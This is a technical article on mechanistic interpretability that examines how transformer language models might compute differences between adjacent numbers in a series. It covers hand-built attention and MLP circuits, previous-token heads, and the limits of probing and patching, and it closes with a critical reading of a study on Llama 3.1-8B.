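# Circuits for computing differences between adjacent positions in transformer language models

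## What a difference between positions is, and what would count as a circuit for it

The first differences of a number series are the changes from each number to the next. For the series 403, 405, 400, they are +2 and −5. The first difference at item t, or step for short, is x_t − x_(t−1). It is an open question whether transformers, the neural networks behind most current language models, compute steps internally, which of their parts do so, and whether different models do it the same way. This question belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the computations inside trained networks.

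A language model predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Often this takes no arithmetic, but some number series can be predicted only from the differences between successive numbers. Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 10,000 such series in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B*. The differences are random up to the seventeenth number and then repeat in the same order, but no number occurs twice. One series contains 411, 417, 409 early on and ends with 444, 450. The next number is 442, because a difference of +6 was followed by −8 the first time. The model cannot copy 442 from earlier in the series, because it has not appeared there.

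Predicting the next position of an object moving at constant speed is an easier problem of the same kind. The next position is x_t + (x_t − x_(t−1)), which equals 2x_t − x_(t−1). A network could compute the second form without ever representing the step, x_t − x_(t−1), as a separate quantity. Correct predictions alone therefore don't show whether the network computes the difference, and finding out requires examining its parts.

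### The parts of a transformer

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, numbers or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a vector. In the standard account, from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), each position has one running vector called the residual stream. The stream starts as the token's vector, and each layer adds its output to the stream. Different layers can use different directions in the vector space, so one vector can hold many separate pieces of information.

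Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query vector and compares it with key vectors from that position and all earlier ones. The resulting scores, normalized to sum to one, determine how much the head reads from each position. The head's QK (query-key) part computes these scores, and its OV (output-value) part applies a linear transformation to the vectors the head reads to produce what it writes.

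The other half of a layer is the MLP, a small nonlinear network. It adds W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂ to the stream, where h is the vector at one position and σ is a nonlinear function (notation from the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The MLP applies this formula to each position separately. At the position of 409, it cannot use 417 until an attention head has carried 417 there, so a circuit that compares two positions needs at least one attention head.

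Previous-token heads and induction heads come up repeatedly in this field. A previous-token head attends mainly to the position just before its own. Elhage and colleagues found one in the first layer of a two-layer model without MLPs, and it also attended slightly to the current token and the token two back. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. In the two-layer model, the induction head relied on the previous-token head, which had already added information about the preceding token to each position. The induction head matched the current token against this information, attended to the token after the earlier occurrence, and raised that token's probability, even on repeated random tokens.

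A search for an earlier occurrence of the same number would fail on 444, 450, because 450 has not appeared before. A similar search could succeed if the model stored the steps between adjacent numbers and matched those instead. Chowdhury and colleagues report that Llama 3.1-8B does this.

Adjacent items in a series are not always adjacent tokens. The Llama 3.1 tokenizer turns each integer from 0 to 999 into one token and each comma into another, so neighbouring numbers in a comma-separated series are two tokens apart. A strict previous-token head at 409 therefore attends to a comma, not to the previous number. A mechanism that works for adjacent tokens need not work for adjacent items, or vice versa.

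### What makes a circuit a differencing circuit

Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computational graph in which components or features, and the connections between them, jointly contribute to a behaviour. A differencing circuit reads a quantity x_t at one position and x_(t−1) at the position before it, and writes their difference, x_t − x_(t−1), in a form that later layers use. The two values affect its output only through their difference, so adding 33 to both leaves the output unchanged.

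That property separates subtraction from three computations that resemble it. The table gives what each would produce for three pairs of neighbouring numbers.

| Computation | 417 → 409 | 450 → 442 | 450 → 449 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differencing | −8 | −8 | −1 |
| Joining the two values | 417 with 409 | 450 with 442 | 450 with 449 |
| Judging which is larger | down | down | down |
| Looking up a memorised successor | 410 | 443 | 450 |

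Joining is the easiest to mistake for differencing because both start with the same wiring. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A previous-token head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the mixture. The output depends on both neighbouring values, but the circuit doesn't subtract one from the other. A network could treat number pairs the same way, by learning a separate response to each pair.

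A circuit that determines only which of two numbers is larger compares them but does not give the size of the change. Successor lookup ignores the earlier number. A model whose training text often had 410 after 409 can continue 407, 408, 409 from the last number alone, so a series that counts up by one is a poor test of differencing.

### Four ways of looking inside

Probing means training a simple model, usually a linear one, to read a quantity out of the activations. The researcher runs the network on many inputs, saves the vectors at one position and layer, fits weights that predict the quantity, and tests them on held-out inputs. As a control, Chowdhury and colleagues also tried to read each quantity from a position where they did not expect to find it. A good score shows that the information is present there in linear form. A bad score does not establish that the information is absent,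 because the researcher may have probed for the wrong quantity. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello, where linear probes for "black" and "white" pieces reached 62–75% accuracy and probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99%.

Activation patching replaces activations in one run with those from another. For example, the intact prompt might be a series ending 417, 409 and the corrupted prompt a flat series of 100s. Copying activations from the intact run into the corrupted one, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising, tests whether they suffice to restore the behaviour. Copying the other way, which they call noising, tests whether the behaviour needs the activations that were replaced. The results can differ. In the "Nobel Peace" circuit, denoising finds only the neuron,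 since restoring "Nobel" leaves "Peace" corrupted, while noising also finds the head and both words. Subtraction also depends on two inputs. Restoring only the copy of 417 in the run of 100s would make a working differencing circuit write 100 − 417 = −317, a step found in neither prompt. Such states may also be unlike anything in training, and *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) lists them among the method's pitfalls, along with the choice of corrupted prompt.

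Ablation removes a component's output, or replaces it with an average, to see what depends on it. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers to take a number N, a base B and a digit position D and return that digit of N written in base B. When they stopped the output positions from reading the token that holds D, accuracy fell from 99.83% to 32.06%. This shows that the route matters, but not what information passes along it. Likewise, removing the head that moves 417 to the position of 409 would damage subtraction, comparison and joining, so the damage would not show which of them the model computes. Ablation can also understate a head's importance, because other heads sometimes take over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which such backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect.

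Patching and ablation mostly change one component at a time, so they can miss interactions between components. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) proved that on idealised linear connections, single-site patching cannot detect certain interactions between two components. In GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, the paper found no interaction that single-site patching missed completely, but patching both sites at once made the predicted interaction over ten times more visible in 171 of 185 runs. It is less clear how much this matters in practice, since changing an upstream head in a well-studied GPT-2 circuit moved the measured effect of a later head by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size. For a differencing circuit, the risk of missing an interaction is greatest where later layers search for a step or apply a threshold to it, because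 the effect of either of the two numbers being compared then depends on the other.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns features without labels. It is trained to rebuild a vector h from a much larger set of units z, with a penalty that keeps most of them at zero. In the basic version, training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where ĥ is the rebuilt vector and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each unit corresponds to a direction in activation space, and one may be active only when a series drops. That would be a useful lead, but the evidence would be only correlational until someone changed the feature and checked the effect on the output. Barez and colleagues note that the features also vary between training runs of the autoencoder. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites evaluations in which they did not consistently beat simple linear baselines on probing tasks.

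### Why a successful linear probe does not show subtraction

Suppose that a vector h contains both numbers in linear form, so that one probe reads u·h ≈ x_t and another reads v·h ≈ x_(t−1). Subtract the second from the first:

(u − v)·h ≈ x_t − x_(t−1)

The left side is a linear probe with weights u − v. Training a probe for the step will find these weights or better ones even if the network only copied the earlier number to the later position, in which case the subtraction happened in the probe.

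Precision limits how well a probe can recover a step by subtracting its readouts of two numbers. Suppose the numbers are spread evenly over 0 to 999, the steps between them range from −9 to +9, and each readout has a typical error of 4. Both readouts look almost perfect on the numbers themselves. But independent errors of 4 combine to about 5.7, and the typical step is about 5.6, so the subtracted readout is half noise. An accurate probe for small steps therefore shows that the state holds either the step itself or both numbers very precisely, but it doesn't show which.

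The copy ceiling, a baseline for probes proposed in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026), cannot show whether a network has computed an ordinary difference. The ceiling is the score a probe gets from codes of the inputs alone, with one slot for each possible value. A state that holds only f(a) + g(b), one function of each input, cannot beat it. The paper's targets are remainders such as (a + b) mod 5, which no such sum gets right for every pair of digits, so a score above the ceiling means that the network has combined the two inputs. For an ordinary difference, the slot for 409 contributes 409 and the slot for 417 contributes −417, so the baseline is already exact and no score can beat it. Even a network that wrote the difference along a dedicated direction w would add w·x_t − w·x_(t−1), which is also a sum of one function of each number.

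*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), a study of arithmetic in three language models, found 1,445 of 1,620 candidate cases (89%) decodable. But a quantity can be decodable without the model using it. Darade and Thorat's probes read the quotient N/B^D at the token holding D with an R² of 0.96 (1 is perfect), which seems to fit a model that works through the textbook formula. They then replaced what the output positions read from that token with material from other prompts. When the other prompt differed only in N or only in B, no answer changed, although the quotient was different. When it differed only in D, 99.84% of answers switched. This route therefore carried D, not the quotient. Some of these quantities were also highly decodable in the networks before any training. The test covers one route and does not explain how the output positions finish the calculation, but it shows that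 a good probe result is not enough to establish that the model uses a quantity as a computational step.

Merin found a similar split in Qwen2.5-7B on prompts asking for the capital of the country in which a given city lies. A simple readout at the last token identified the country with 92–100% accuracy from layer 12 on. Replacing the whole state at that token with the state from another prompt, at layers up to 20, did not change the answer. The same swap at the city's token changed the answer in 82–84% of prompts. So the position where a quantity is easiest to read may not be where the model uses it.

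Better evidence for differencing comes from examining single components and intervening on them. If the output of one MLP or head is the same for 417 → 409 and 450 → 442 but changes for 450 → 449, it encodes the step between the numbers and not the numbers themselves. If replacing that output with the output for a different step shifts the prediction by the corresponding amount, later layers use it.

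### Finding the same circuit twice

Universality is the hypothesis that different networks learn the same features and circuits. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak form, in which networks share algorithms but encode them differently, from a strong form, in which their internal representations also converge. They find better support for the weak form.

Modular addition, (a + b) mod n, has been the test case for the universality hypothesis. A 2023 study by Zhong and colleagues reported disjoint circuits in networks trained on identical data, which looked like a counterexample. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) argues that these supposedly different networks have equivalent geometry, so the hypothesis may survive. The answer depends partly on what counts as "the same". In *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), features from separate training runs match only after a rotation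 of the activation space, so a coordinate-by-coordinate comparison would miss the match. *What, Where, and How* (2026) argues against treating universality as a single yes-or-no question, and splits it into parts that have different answers.

The main circuit had 17 of 18 connections in common across Darade and Thorat's three training runs, but those runs used the same architecture and task. Agreement between language models that different companies trained on different data would be much stronger evidence.

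### Four questions for any claimed differencing circuit

1. Is the difference represented? A probe or a sparse autoencoder feature can support a yes, provided that the two numbers sitting side by side would not give the same result.
2. Is it used? This takes an intervention that changes the step and shifts the output to match.
3. Which components compute it? An answer names the head that brings the earlier value over and the place where the subtraction happens, which may be the input weights of a later component.
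4. Has it been found in another model or task? An answer says whether the match is in the algorithm, the components or the directions in activation space.

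## How attention and MLP layers can subtract the previous position

Because a head's attention weights are never negative and sum to one, the head can only average the vectors it reads. Its output at position t is

o_t = OV · (a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a_t x_t)

where a_j is the attention weight on x_j, the vector at position j. The part in brackets is the average. An average of 403 and 405 can be 403, 405 or anything in between, but it can't be 2. To subtract, a transformer needs a minus sign from somewhere other than the attention weights. The sign can come from the OV matrix of the head that reads the previous number, from a second head, or from an MLP.

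### A differencing circuit built by hand

In the simplest case, one direction of the residual stream holds the number at each position, and one head attends only to the previous number. If the head reads from that direction and writes back to it, the stream afterwards holds

y_t = x_t + OV · x_(t−1)

The x_t term comes for free, because it is already in the stream. With OV = −I, where I is the identity matrix, the head writes the exact negative of what it reads, and y_t is the first difference. For the series 403, 405, 400:

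| Number | Head reads | Head writes | Stream afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 403 | 403 (itself) | −403 | 0 |
| 405 | 403 | −403 | +2 |
| 400 | 405 | −405 | −5 |

The step of 0 in the first row is not in the series. The first number has no predecessor, but the attention weights must still sum to one, so the head reads the number itself in place of a predecessor.

The head doesn't need to attend perfectly. Because the weights sum to one, subtracting the average from x_t gives a weighted average of differences:

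x_t − (a₁x₁ + … + a_t x_t) = a₁(x_t − x₁) + … + a_t(x_t − x_t)

Suppose that at 400 the head puts 70% of its attention on 405, 20% on 403 and 10% on 400. It produces 0.7 × (−5) + 0.2 × (−3) + 0.1 × 0 = −4.1. This output mixes the step with other differences, but adding 33 to all three numbers would not change it.

The strength of the OV matrix matters much more. If it multiplies by −0.98 instead of −1, the outputs for 405 and 400 become 10.06 and 3.1, so a drop of 5 looks like a rise of 3. Attention to a token that isn't a number has the same effect. If 40% of the attention goes to a start-of-text token with 0 in the number direction, the head subtracts only 60% of the previous number. A stronger OV matrix could make up for this only if the 40% share stays constant.

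The OV matrix of an actual attention head can't equal −I on the whole residual stream. In GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model from OpenAI, the stream has 768 dimensions and each head works with 64, so a head can reverse the sign of at most 64 independent directions. Representing a number takes far fewer directions than that. The sign also does not constrain where the head attends, since Elhage and colleagues show that the QK and OV operations are separate.

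This one-head circuit overwrites the current number with the step, so the position of 405 holds only +2. A model usually needs both the last number and the step to predict the next item. Two other designs avoid this problem. In the two-head design, one head attends to the current number and writes +x_t into unused directions, while another attends to the previous number and writes −x_(t−1) into the same directions. The heads' outputs are added together, so those directions hold the step and the original number remains unchanged.

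In the MLP design, the head simply copies the previous number into unused directions, with a positive sign, and two neurons do the subtraction:

ReLU(x_t − x_(t−1)) − ReLU(x_(t−1) − x_t) = x_t − x_(t−1)

ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. At 405, the left neuron outputs 2 and the right neuron outputs 0. At 400, they output 0 and 5, and the output weights turn the 5 into −5. A trained MLP could also use the same inputs to represent "fell by about five" without computing the exact difference.

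Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, used a subtraction of this kind in a proof about what transformers can compute. One step of their construction divides each position's index by a fixed number m and checks whether the whole-number result is the same as at the previous position. A layer writes the difference between the two results, x − y, to a temporary cell, and an MLP outputs 1 if the difference is zero and 0 otherwise. The next layer adds y − x to the cell, which clears it, leaving only the yes-or-no answer. In a trained network that worked this way, a probe placed one layer too late would miss the difference.

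The proof must also handle normalisation, which rescales the stream before each layer reads it. Dividing a single stored number by its own size would leave only its sign, so Merrill and Sabharwal store a number z as the four values z, 1, −z and −1, which preserves its size relative to 1. A real transformer normalises the whole vector at once, so later layers read the step multiplied by a factor that depends on everything else in the stream.

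### How a head finds the previous position

All these designs need a head that attends to the previous position. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer can compute the index of that position by counting. Two heads spread their attention evenly over all positions so far. One averages a marker that is 1 at the first position and 0 elsewhere, and the other averages a marker that is 0 at the first position and 1 elsewhere. At the third position the averages are 1/3 and 2/3, and dividing the second by the first gives 2, the index of the previous position. A head in the next layer uses this index as its query. The proof assumes idealised attention, which puts all its weight on the best match.

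A single attention head can attend to the previous position if the model has suitable position embeddings. These are vectors, one per position, that many models add to the token embeddings before the first layer. If they consist of sine and cosine waves, moving one position along rotates the vector. Elhage and colleagues note that the head's QK matrix can pick out any fixed offset by applying the matching rotation.

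*The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* examines a trained two-layer transformer without MLPs, running it with the position embeddings alone, the token embeddings alone, and both. With positions alone, one first-layer head put all its attention on the previous token. With random tokens added, the head split most of its attention between the previous token and the start-of-text token, and gave about 7% each to the current token and the token two back. Because the previous token then gets only part of the attention, the head would need a stronger OV matrix to subtract correctly.

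GPT-2 small identifies the previous position less directly. It has a learned vector for each of 1,024 positions, and a head could in principle match each vector to the one before it, but the model's main previous-token heads must get the exact order from somewhere else. Averaging the vectors in blocks of ten, so that ten neighbouring positions share one vector, barely changes these heads' attention patterns.

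Information about token order comes from the rule that a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Because of this rule, heads in the first layers that spread their attention roughly evenly write something slightly different at each position. In layers 2 and 3 (counting from 0), several heads give higher scores to more recent tokens but a lower score to the current token, so the previous token gets the highest score. These heads are imprecise. Head 3 in layer 3 gives the previous token about twice as much attention as everything else combined, while for head 11 in layer 4 the ratio is about a hundred to one. Head 11 seems to combine the signals of the less precise heads, because blurring the position information just before layer 4 affects it little, while the same blurring before layer 2 badly disrupts the heads there.

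Head 11 also has trouble when two consecutive tokens are identical. For a differencing circuit, that is the case where the step is zero.

Many newer models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate queries and keys by angles that grow with position. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, studied heads that attend at a fixed offset in Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-7B. Before the rotation, the queries and keys of such a head point in nearly the same direction for every token. The score from position i to position j is then approximately

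Σ_l A_l · cos(θ_l(i − j) + φ_l)

where the θ_l are the fixed RoPE frequencies, and the amplitudes A_l and phases φ_l hardly depend on the tokens. Only the offset i − j matters, and the high and medium frequencies add up to a peak at one particular offset. The pattern persisted on random prompts. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) describes a previous-token head of this type in the first layer of Gemma 7B, so a RoPE model doesn't need GPT-2's chain of layers.

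Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, compared previous-token heads in seven models. The QK matrices of the strongest heads were strongly rotational in the three models with RoPE, but not in the other four. In each RoPE model, induction disappeared when Li changed a single previous-token head by removing the part of its RoPE interaction that distinguishes backward offsets from forward ones. Seven models is a small sample, although the two groups did not overlap.

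Li suggests that models with learned position embeddings can find the previous token by matching the vectors of adjacent positions. The result with blocks of ten rules this out for the original position vectors in GPT-2 small, but it could still be true of the position signals that earlier heads write.

In a comma-separated series, the head would have to attend two tokens back to reach the previous number. Cheng and colleagues found heads with offsets of 0, 1 and 2 in Qwen2.5-7B. The small two-layer model also has a head that looks two tokens back, but it is imprecise. Even with position embeddings alone, it put about 59% of its attention two tokens back and 28% on the previous token. A model could also use two steps, with one head copying a number to the comma after it and another copying it from the comma to the next number.

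### Minus signs in trained models

Trained models contain heads that write the negative of what they read. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024) analysed the best-studied one, head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, in *Copy Suppression*. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again because the word has just appeared. The head attends back to "love" and writes a vector that lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

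The minus sign comes from the head's OV matrix. McDougall and colleagues calculated how attending to each vocabulary token changes every possible next token's score. For 84.70% of tokens, the attended token was among the ten that the head suppressed most.

To test how much of the head's behaviour this mechanism explains, they deleted everything the head writes except the part that suppresses the token it attends to, and kept that part only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. This stripped-down head preserved 76.9% of the original head's direct effect on the model's predictions, averaged over ordinary web text.

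A copy suppression head attends based on what the model is about to predict, not on position, and it lowers a word's score instead of subtracting a quantity, so it does not perform differencing. It does show that training can produce an OV matrix that is negative for almost the whole vocabulary. Negative heads also occur in the small recurrence model of *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024).

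A much smaller model can learn to contrast two inputs. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained a one-layer model with two heads to read sequences such as "John Mary Mary" and produce the name that occurs only once. One head's output aligned best with the sum of the two name vectors, and the other's with the correct name's vector minus the incorrect one's. Adding the two outputs cancels the wrong name, although the contrasting head also wrote some of the sum. This difference is between two identities, so it has no numerical size, and the names need not be adjacent.

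Some components subtract a signal to erase it. Elhage and colleagues suggested that later components might free up space in the residual stream by writing the negative of earlier signals. In the four-layer model gelu-4l, one head in layer 0 writes a signal that stays in the stream through layer 1, and six heads in layer 2 then remove about 90% of it. Most of this removal disappears if the original signal is taken out of the layer 2 heads' input. This is also not a differencing circuit, because it cancels a signal that is no longer needed and leaves close to nothing instead of the amount of change.

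GPT-2 small comes closer to real subtraction when it handles repeated words. *Duplicate token neurons in the first layer of GPT-2* traces the input of one neuron in the first MLP. Suppose a word appears at positions 200 and 500. At position 500, a head that attends to identical tokens splits its attention between the two copies, so it outputs the average of a signal P at those positions, (P₂₀₀ + P₅₀₀)/2. Other heads and the position embedding together add roughly −P₅₀₀, which leaves (P₂₀₀ − P₅₀₀)/2. P decreases almost linearly with position, so this difference is roughly proportional to the distance between the copies. An average distance of 100 tokens raises the neuron's input by about 1.0.

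Here several heads together compute a difference, and an MLP neuron receives it. But the difference is between the positions of two copies of a word in the text. The analysis also relies on approximations and does not show whether later layers use the neuron.

### Numbers that lie on a curve

The hand-built circuit relied on a number being represented along one straight direction, but trained models often represent numbers in other ways. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, places line breaks in fixed-width text. The model tracks the number of characters since the last line break. As this count rises from 1 to 150, the vector representing it moves along a twisting curve, most of which fits in six dimensions. The curve keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable without long vectors, whereas a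 straight line would need either very long vectors for large counts or very small gaps between neighbouring counts.

Subtracting two points on a curve gives a vector whose direction depends on where the points are. Take a made-up code that places the numbers 0 to 999 around a circle:

f(n) = (cos(2πn/1000), sin(2πn/1000))

Near 0, a step of +2 gives a short vector that points up. Near 250, the same step points left, and near 500 it points down. A later layer that maps "up" to a rise would detect a rise near 0, no change near 250 and a fall near 500.

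A linear probe can still do well on such a code. Gurnee and colleagues used one to read the character count from Haiku's residual stream with an R² of 0.985. If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, the typical error would be about 5, which is too large to detect a step of 2 by subtracting two readouts.

Haiku avoids this problem by comparing the numbers inside the attention scores. The model stores the line width at the line-break token, on a curve similar to the count's. In certain heads, the QK matrix rotates one curve relative to the other so that a count of i lines up with a width slightly larger than i. The score peaks when the width exceeds the count by a particular amount, and the head then attends to the line break. Several heads with different offsets together cover the range of remaining characters. Changing the stored estimate of characters remaining also changed the model's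 decision to break the line.

Rotation requires at least two dimensions. If each number were a single value, the score would be the product of the two, which keeps growing and has no peak at a given difference. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* describes a small transformer that, when trained on line breaks, formed a curve for character counts similar to Haiku's. Removing the curve hurt performance.

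Haiku's circuit computes the difference between a running count and a line width stored many tokens earlier, and later layers use the result. The same mechanism could in principle compare neighbouring numbers instead. A head tuned to a difference of +2 would attend to the previous number when the series had just risen by about 2, and otherwise to some neutral token.

*How transformers can compute distances along a curve locally* proposes an alternative in which the MLP does most of the computation. This method is a simplified version of how GPT-2 appears to measure the distance between repeated words. A short piece of a smooth curve is almost straight, so subtraction works there if the network can identify the piece.

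1. Two heads write f(x_t) and −f(x_(t−1)) into unused directions, where they add up to a difference vector d.
2. The MLP has a set of "sentry" points, spread evenly along the curve. Each sentry s has two neurons, which switch on only when f(x_t) is close to s.
3. Both neurons receive the same closeness signal g. One also receives +m and the other −m, where m measures how far d points along the curve at s.
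4. The output weights subtract one neuron from the other. When both are on, ReLU(g + m) − ReLU(g − m) = 2m, which is proportional to the step.

Suppose there is a sentry at every multiple of 100 on the circle. For the sequence 403, 405, 400, the sentry at 400 computes both steps, giving 2.00 and −5.00 after scaling. Near 500, a step of +2 points down, but the sentry at 500 has down as its forward direction, so it also gives +2.

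Noise in g affects both neurons equally, so it cancels, as interference does in a twisted pair of wires. But halfway between two sentries, at 450, a step of +2 comes out as about 1.9, and g is so small there that noise can turn off one neuron of a pair but not the other. The method also requires short steps and a curve that doesn't pass close to itself, and a longer curve needs more sentries.

### What the constructions predict

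Each design would leave different traces in a trained model.

| Design | Where the step first appears | Attention pattern | Weight signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One subtracting head | After the attention layer | Previous number | OV close to −I on the number's directions |
| Two heads | After the attention layer | One head on the current number, one on the previous | Opposite OV signs, same output directions |
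| Copying head and MLP | In the MLP | Previous number | Positive OV; neurons weight the two numbers with opposite signs |
| Sentry neurons | In the MLP | One head on the current number, one on the previous | Opposite OV signs; paired neurons share g but have opposite weights on d |
| Rotated curves | In the attention weights | Previous number only when the step fits | Rotation in QK; no negative OV needed |

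In a RoPE model, the step could appear as early as the first layer if each number is a single token. In GPT-2 small, it is more likely to appear in layer 4 or later, because the model's first sharp previous-token head is in layer 4. A head that attends to an earlier occurrence of the same step must be in a later layer than the subtraction.

Changing the numbers while keeping their positions fixed distinguishes rotated curves from the other four designs. With rotated curves, attention should shift as the step changes, while in the others it should stay on the same positions.

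The weight signs are less reliable evidence. Li trained small two-layer models with penalties on particular structures in the QK matrix, and the models still learned induction, but more slowly. A network may likewise subtract in a way that is not in the table. A negative OV matrix is also not enough by itself, because copy suppression and erasure produce one too. It points to differencing only if the head attends to the previous number and reverses the directions that hold its value. If a head attends to the previous number but has a positive OV matrix, any subtraction must happen later, most likely in an MLP.

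## Llama 3.1-8B and number sequences whose steps repeat

Chowdhury and colleagues looked for first differences inside Llama 3.1-8B, an open-weight language model from Meta with 32 layers and 32 attention heads per layer. Each prompt lists the first 29 numbers of a series whose steps repeat and ends in a comma, and the model has to produce the thirtieth number. The second half of the series, where the steps recur, starts at the seventeenth number.

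The table shows part of the example series. Position 0 is the start-of-text token, and commas fill the even positions after it.

| Token position | 23 | 25 | 27 | 31 | 33 | 55 | 57 | 59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 411 | 417 | 409 | 416 | 436 | 444 | 450 | 442 (answer) |
| Step | +7 | +6 | −8 | −2 | +20 | +7 | +6 | −8 |

The answer repeats the −8 that followed the earlier +6. The +20 jump between the two halves is outside the paper's stated step range of −9 to +9.

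Chowdhury and colleagues propose that the model solves the task in three stages:

1. At each number, it computes the step from the previous number and stores it.
2. At the final comma, attention finds the earlier place where the last step was also +6 and retrieves the step that followed, −8.
3. Later layers add the retrieved step to 450.

They call this induction over first differences, because it works like an induction head with steps in place of tokens. They also call it a form of concept induction. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) used that term more narrowly, for heads that copy the meaning of words instead of the exact tokens, for example in translation.

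### How accurate the model is

Across 10,000 series, the model's predictions were off by 4.27 on average and had an R² of 0.9958. Neither figure shows that the model uses the pattern, though Chowdhury and colleagues take the high R² as a sign of strong pattern recognition.

A rule that repeats the last number is off by the size of the next step. If all steps from −9 to +9 except 0 are equally common, its average error is 5. The model's average error is only about 15% smaller.

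R² is even less informative, because it compares the errors with the spread of the numbers. If the numbers spread evenly over 0 to 999, their variance is about 83,300. Repeating the last number has a mean squared error of 31.7, so its score is

R² = 1 − 31.7/83,300 = 0.9996

This is higher than the model's score. The model would do better only if the numbers had a standard deviation below about 87, but the paper gives only their range.

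With evenly spread numbers, an R² of 0.9958 corresponds to a mean squared error of about 350. That is large for an average error of 4.27, so a few predictions must be far off. Both figures would fit a model that was exactly right on 95% of the series and about 80 off on the rest. They would also fit a model that was almost never exactly right, but was usually off by 2 or 3 and off by about 185 on one series in a hundred. The share of exact answers would distinguish these cases, but the paper doesn't report it.

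The patching experiments used 100 series on which the model made no error, so at least 100 answers were exactly right. Choosing such series is a sensible way to get a clear signal, but the experiments therefore describe only how the model works when it succeeds. The selection could also favour easy series. For example, if each number in the second half is exactly 20 more than its counterpart in the first, their last digits match, and the model could line up the two halves without using steps.

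Guessing the last number in a series gives a simple baseline for judging a result. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) trained nonlinear probes on Llama-2-7B's hidden states to predict the number the model was about to write. On series with values between −1 and 1, the probe's mean squared error was 0.015. Guessing the last value gave 0.109 and guessing the average of the series gave 0.065, so the probe clearly read more than the general level of the series. The accuracy figures for Llama 3.1-8B are reported without these baselines.

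### What the probes read at position 27

Chowdhury and colleagues trained linear probes to read the step, −8, at position 27, where 409 is, and the last number, 450, at position 57. For each layer, they fitted an ordinary linear regression on 4,500 series and tested it on 500 others. The step became readable after layer 7, with an R² above 0.8 that declined only slightly within the first 16 layers. The last number was readable early on and became gradually less so after layer 8.

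The state at position 27 cannot depend on anything after 409, and no step has repeated by then. If the state holds −8, the model computes steps by default, before anything in the series suggests they will be useful.

The alternative is that position 27 holds precise copies of both numbers and the probe subtracts them. The copies would have to be more precise than the probe's test score indicates, because each probe fitted 4,096 weights, one for each dimension of Llama's hidden states, from only 4,500 series. For normally distributed data, this makes the unexplained variance on new series about eleven times what an ideal linear readout would leave (4,499/403 ≈ 11). A test score of 0.8 therefore suggests that an ideal readout would explain about 98% of the variance, with a typical error of less than 1.

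The model could store copied numbers that precisely. *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations* (Bao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) as evidence that suitable probes can decode numbers from hidden states across a model's layers. The probe results are therefore about equally consistent with the model storing the step and with it storing a pair of numbers.

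The same weakness makes low scores hard to interpret. Even if an ideal readout could explain 90% of the variance in the step, the fitted probe would score about −0.1, so a rough version of the step may be present well before layer 7.

It also limits what the controls can show. Chowdhury and colleagues tried to read the step of position 27 from position 57, and the last number from position 27. Both controls did badly, and the R² for the step was negative. (The figure's caption instead describes the controls as probes trained on shuffled labels.) They conclude that the information is specific to its position, but position 57 could still hold much of the information about the step even if such a probe gets a negative score. A probe at the final comma, position 58, would have been more useful, because if the model retrieves −8 and adds it to 450, the step should become readable there at some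 layer.

### Moving position 27 into a run of 100s

The patching experiment tests whether the model uses the information at position 27. The corrupted prompt is 100 repeated 29 times, so every step is zero. The team copied the hidden state at one position at a time from the intact series into the corrupted run, at a given layer and all later ones. The repeated 100s would not direct attention from the final comma to position 27, so the team also copied that comma's queries, starting one layer later. A query affects only which positions a head attends to, so the queries cannot supply the step themselves.

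If later layers take the step from position 27 and add it to the last number, the prediction should move from 100 to 92 (100 − 8). Patching position 27 raised the probability of 92, or of the corresponding number in other series, provided the patch started at about layer 14 or later.

This is much stronger evidence than the probes provide. The number 92 appears in neither prompt, and the run of 100s contains no step of −8, so the later layers must have combined information from position 27 with the 100 at the end of the corrupted run.

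Layer 14 is only a rough location for the retrieval. A patch that starts at layer 5 also covers layers 14 to 31, so it also makes the information from position 27 available and must fail for another reason. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that the copied activations become entangled with those of the corrupted run.

The experiment also tracks the probability of only one number per series. Disturbing a run of 100s might spread some probability over all the nearby numbers. The probabilities of 91, 93 and 108 would show whether the shift was specific to 92.

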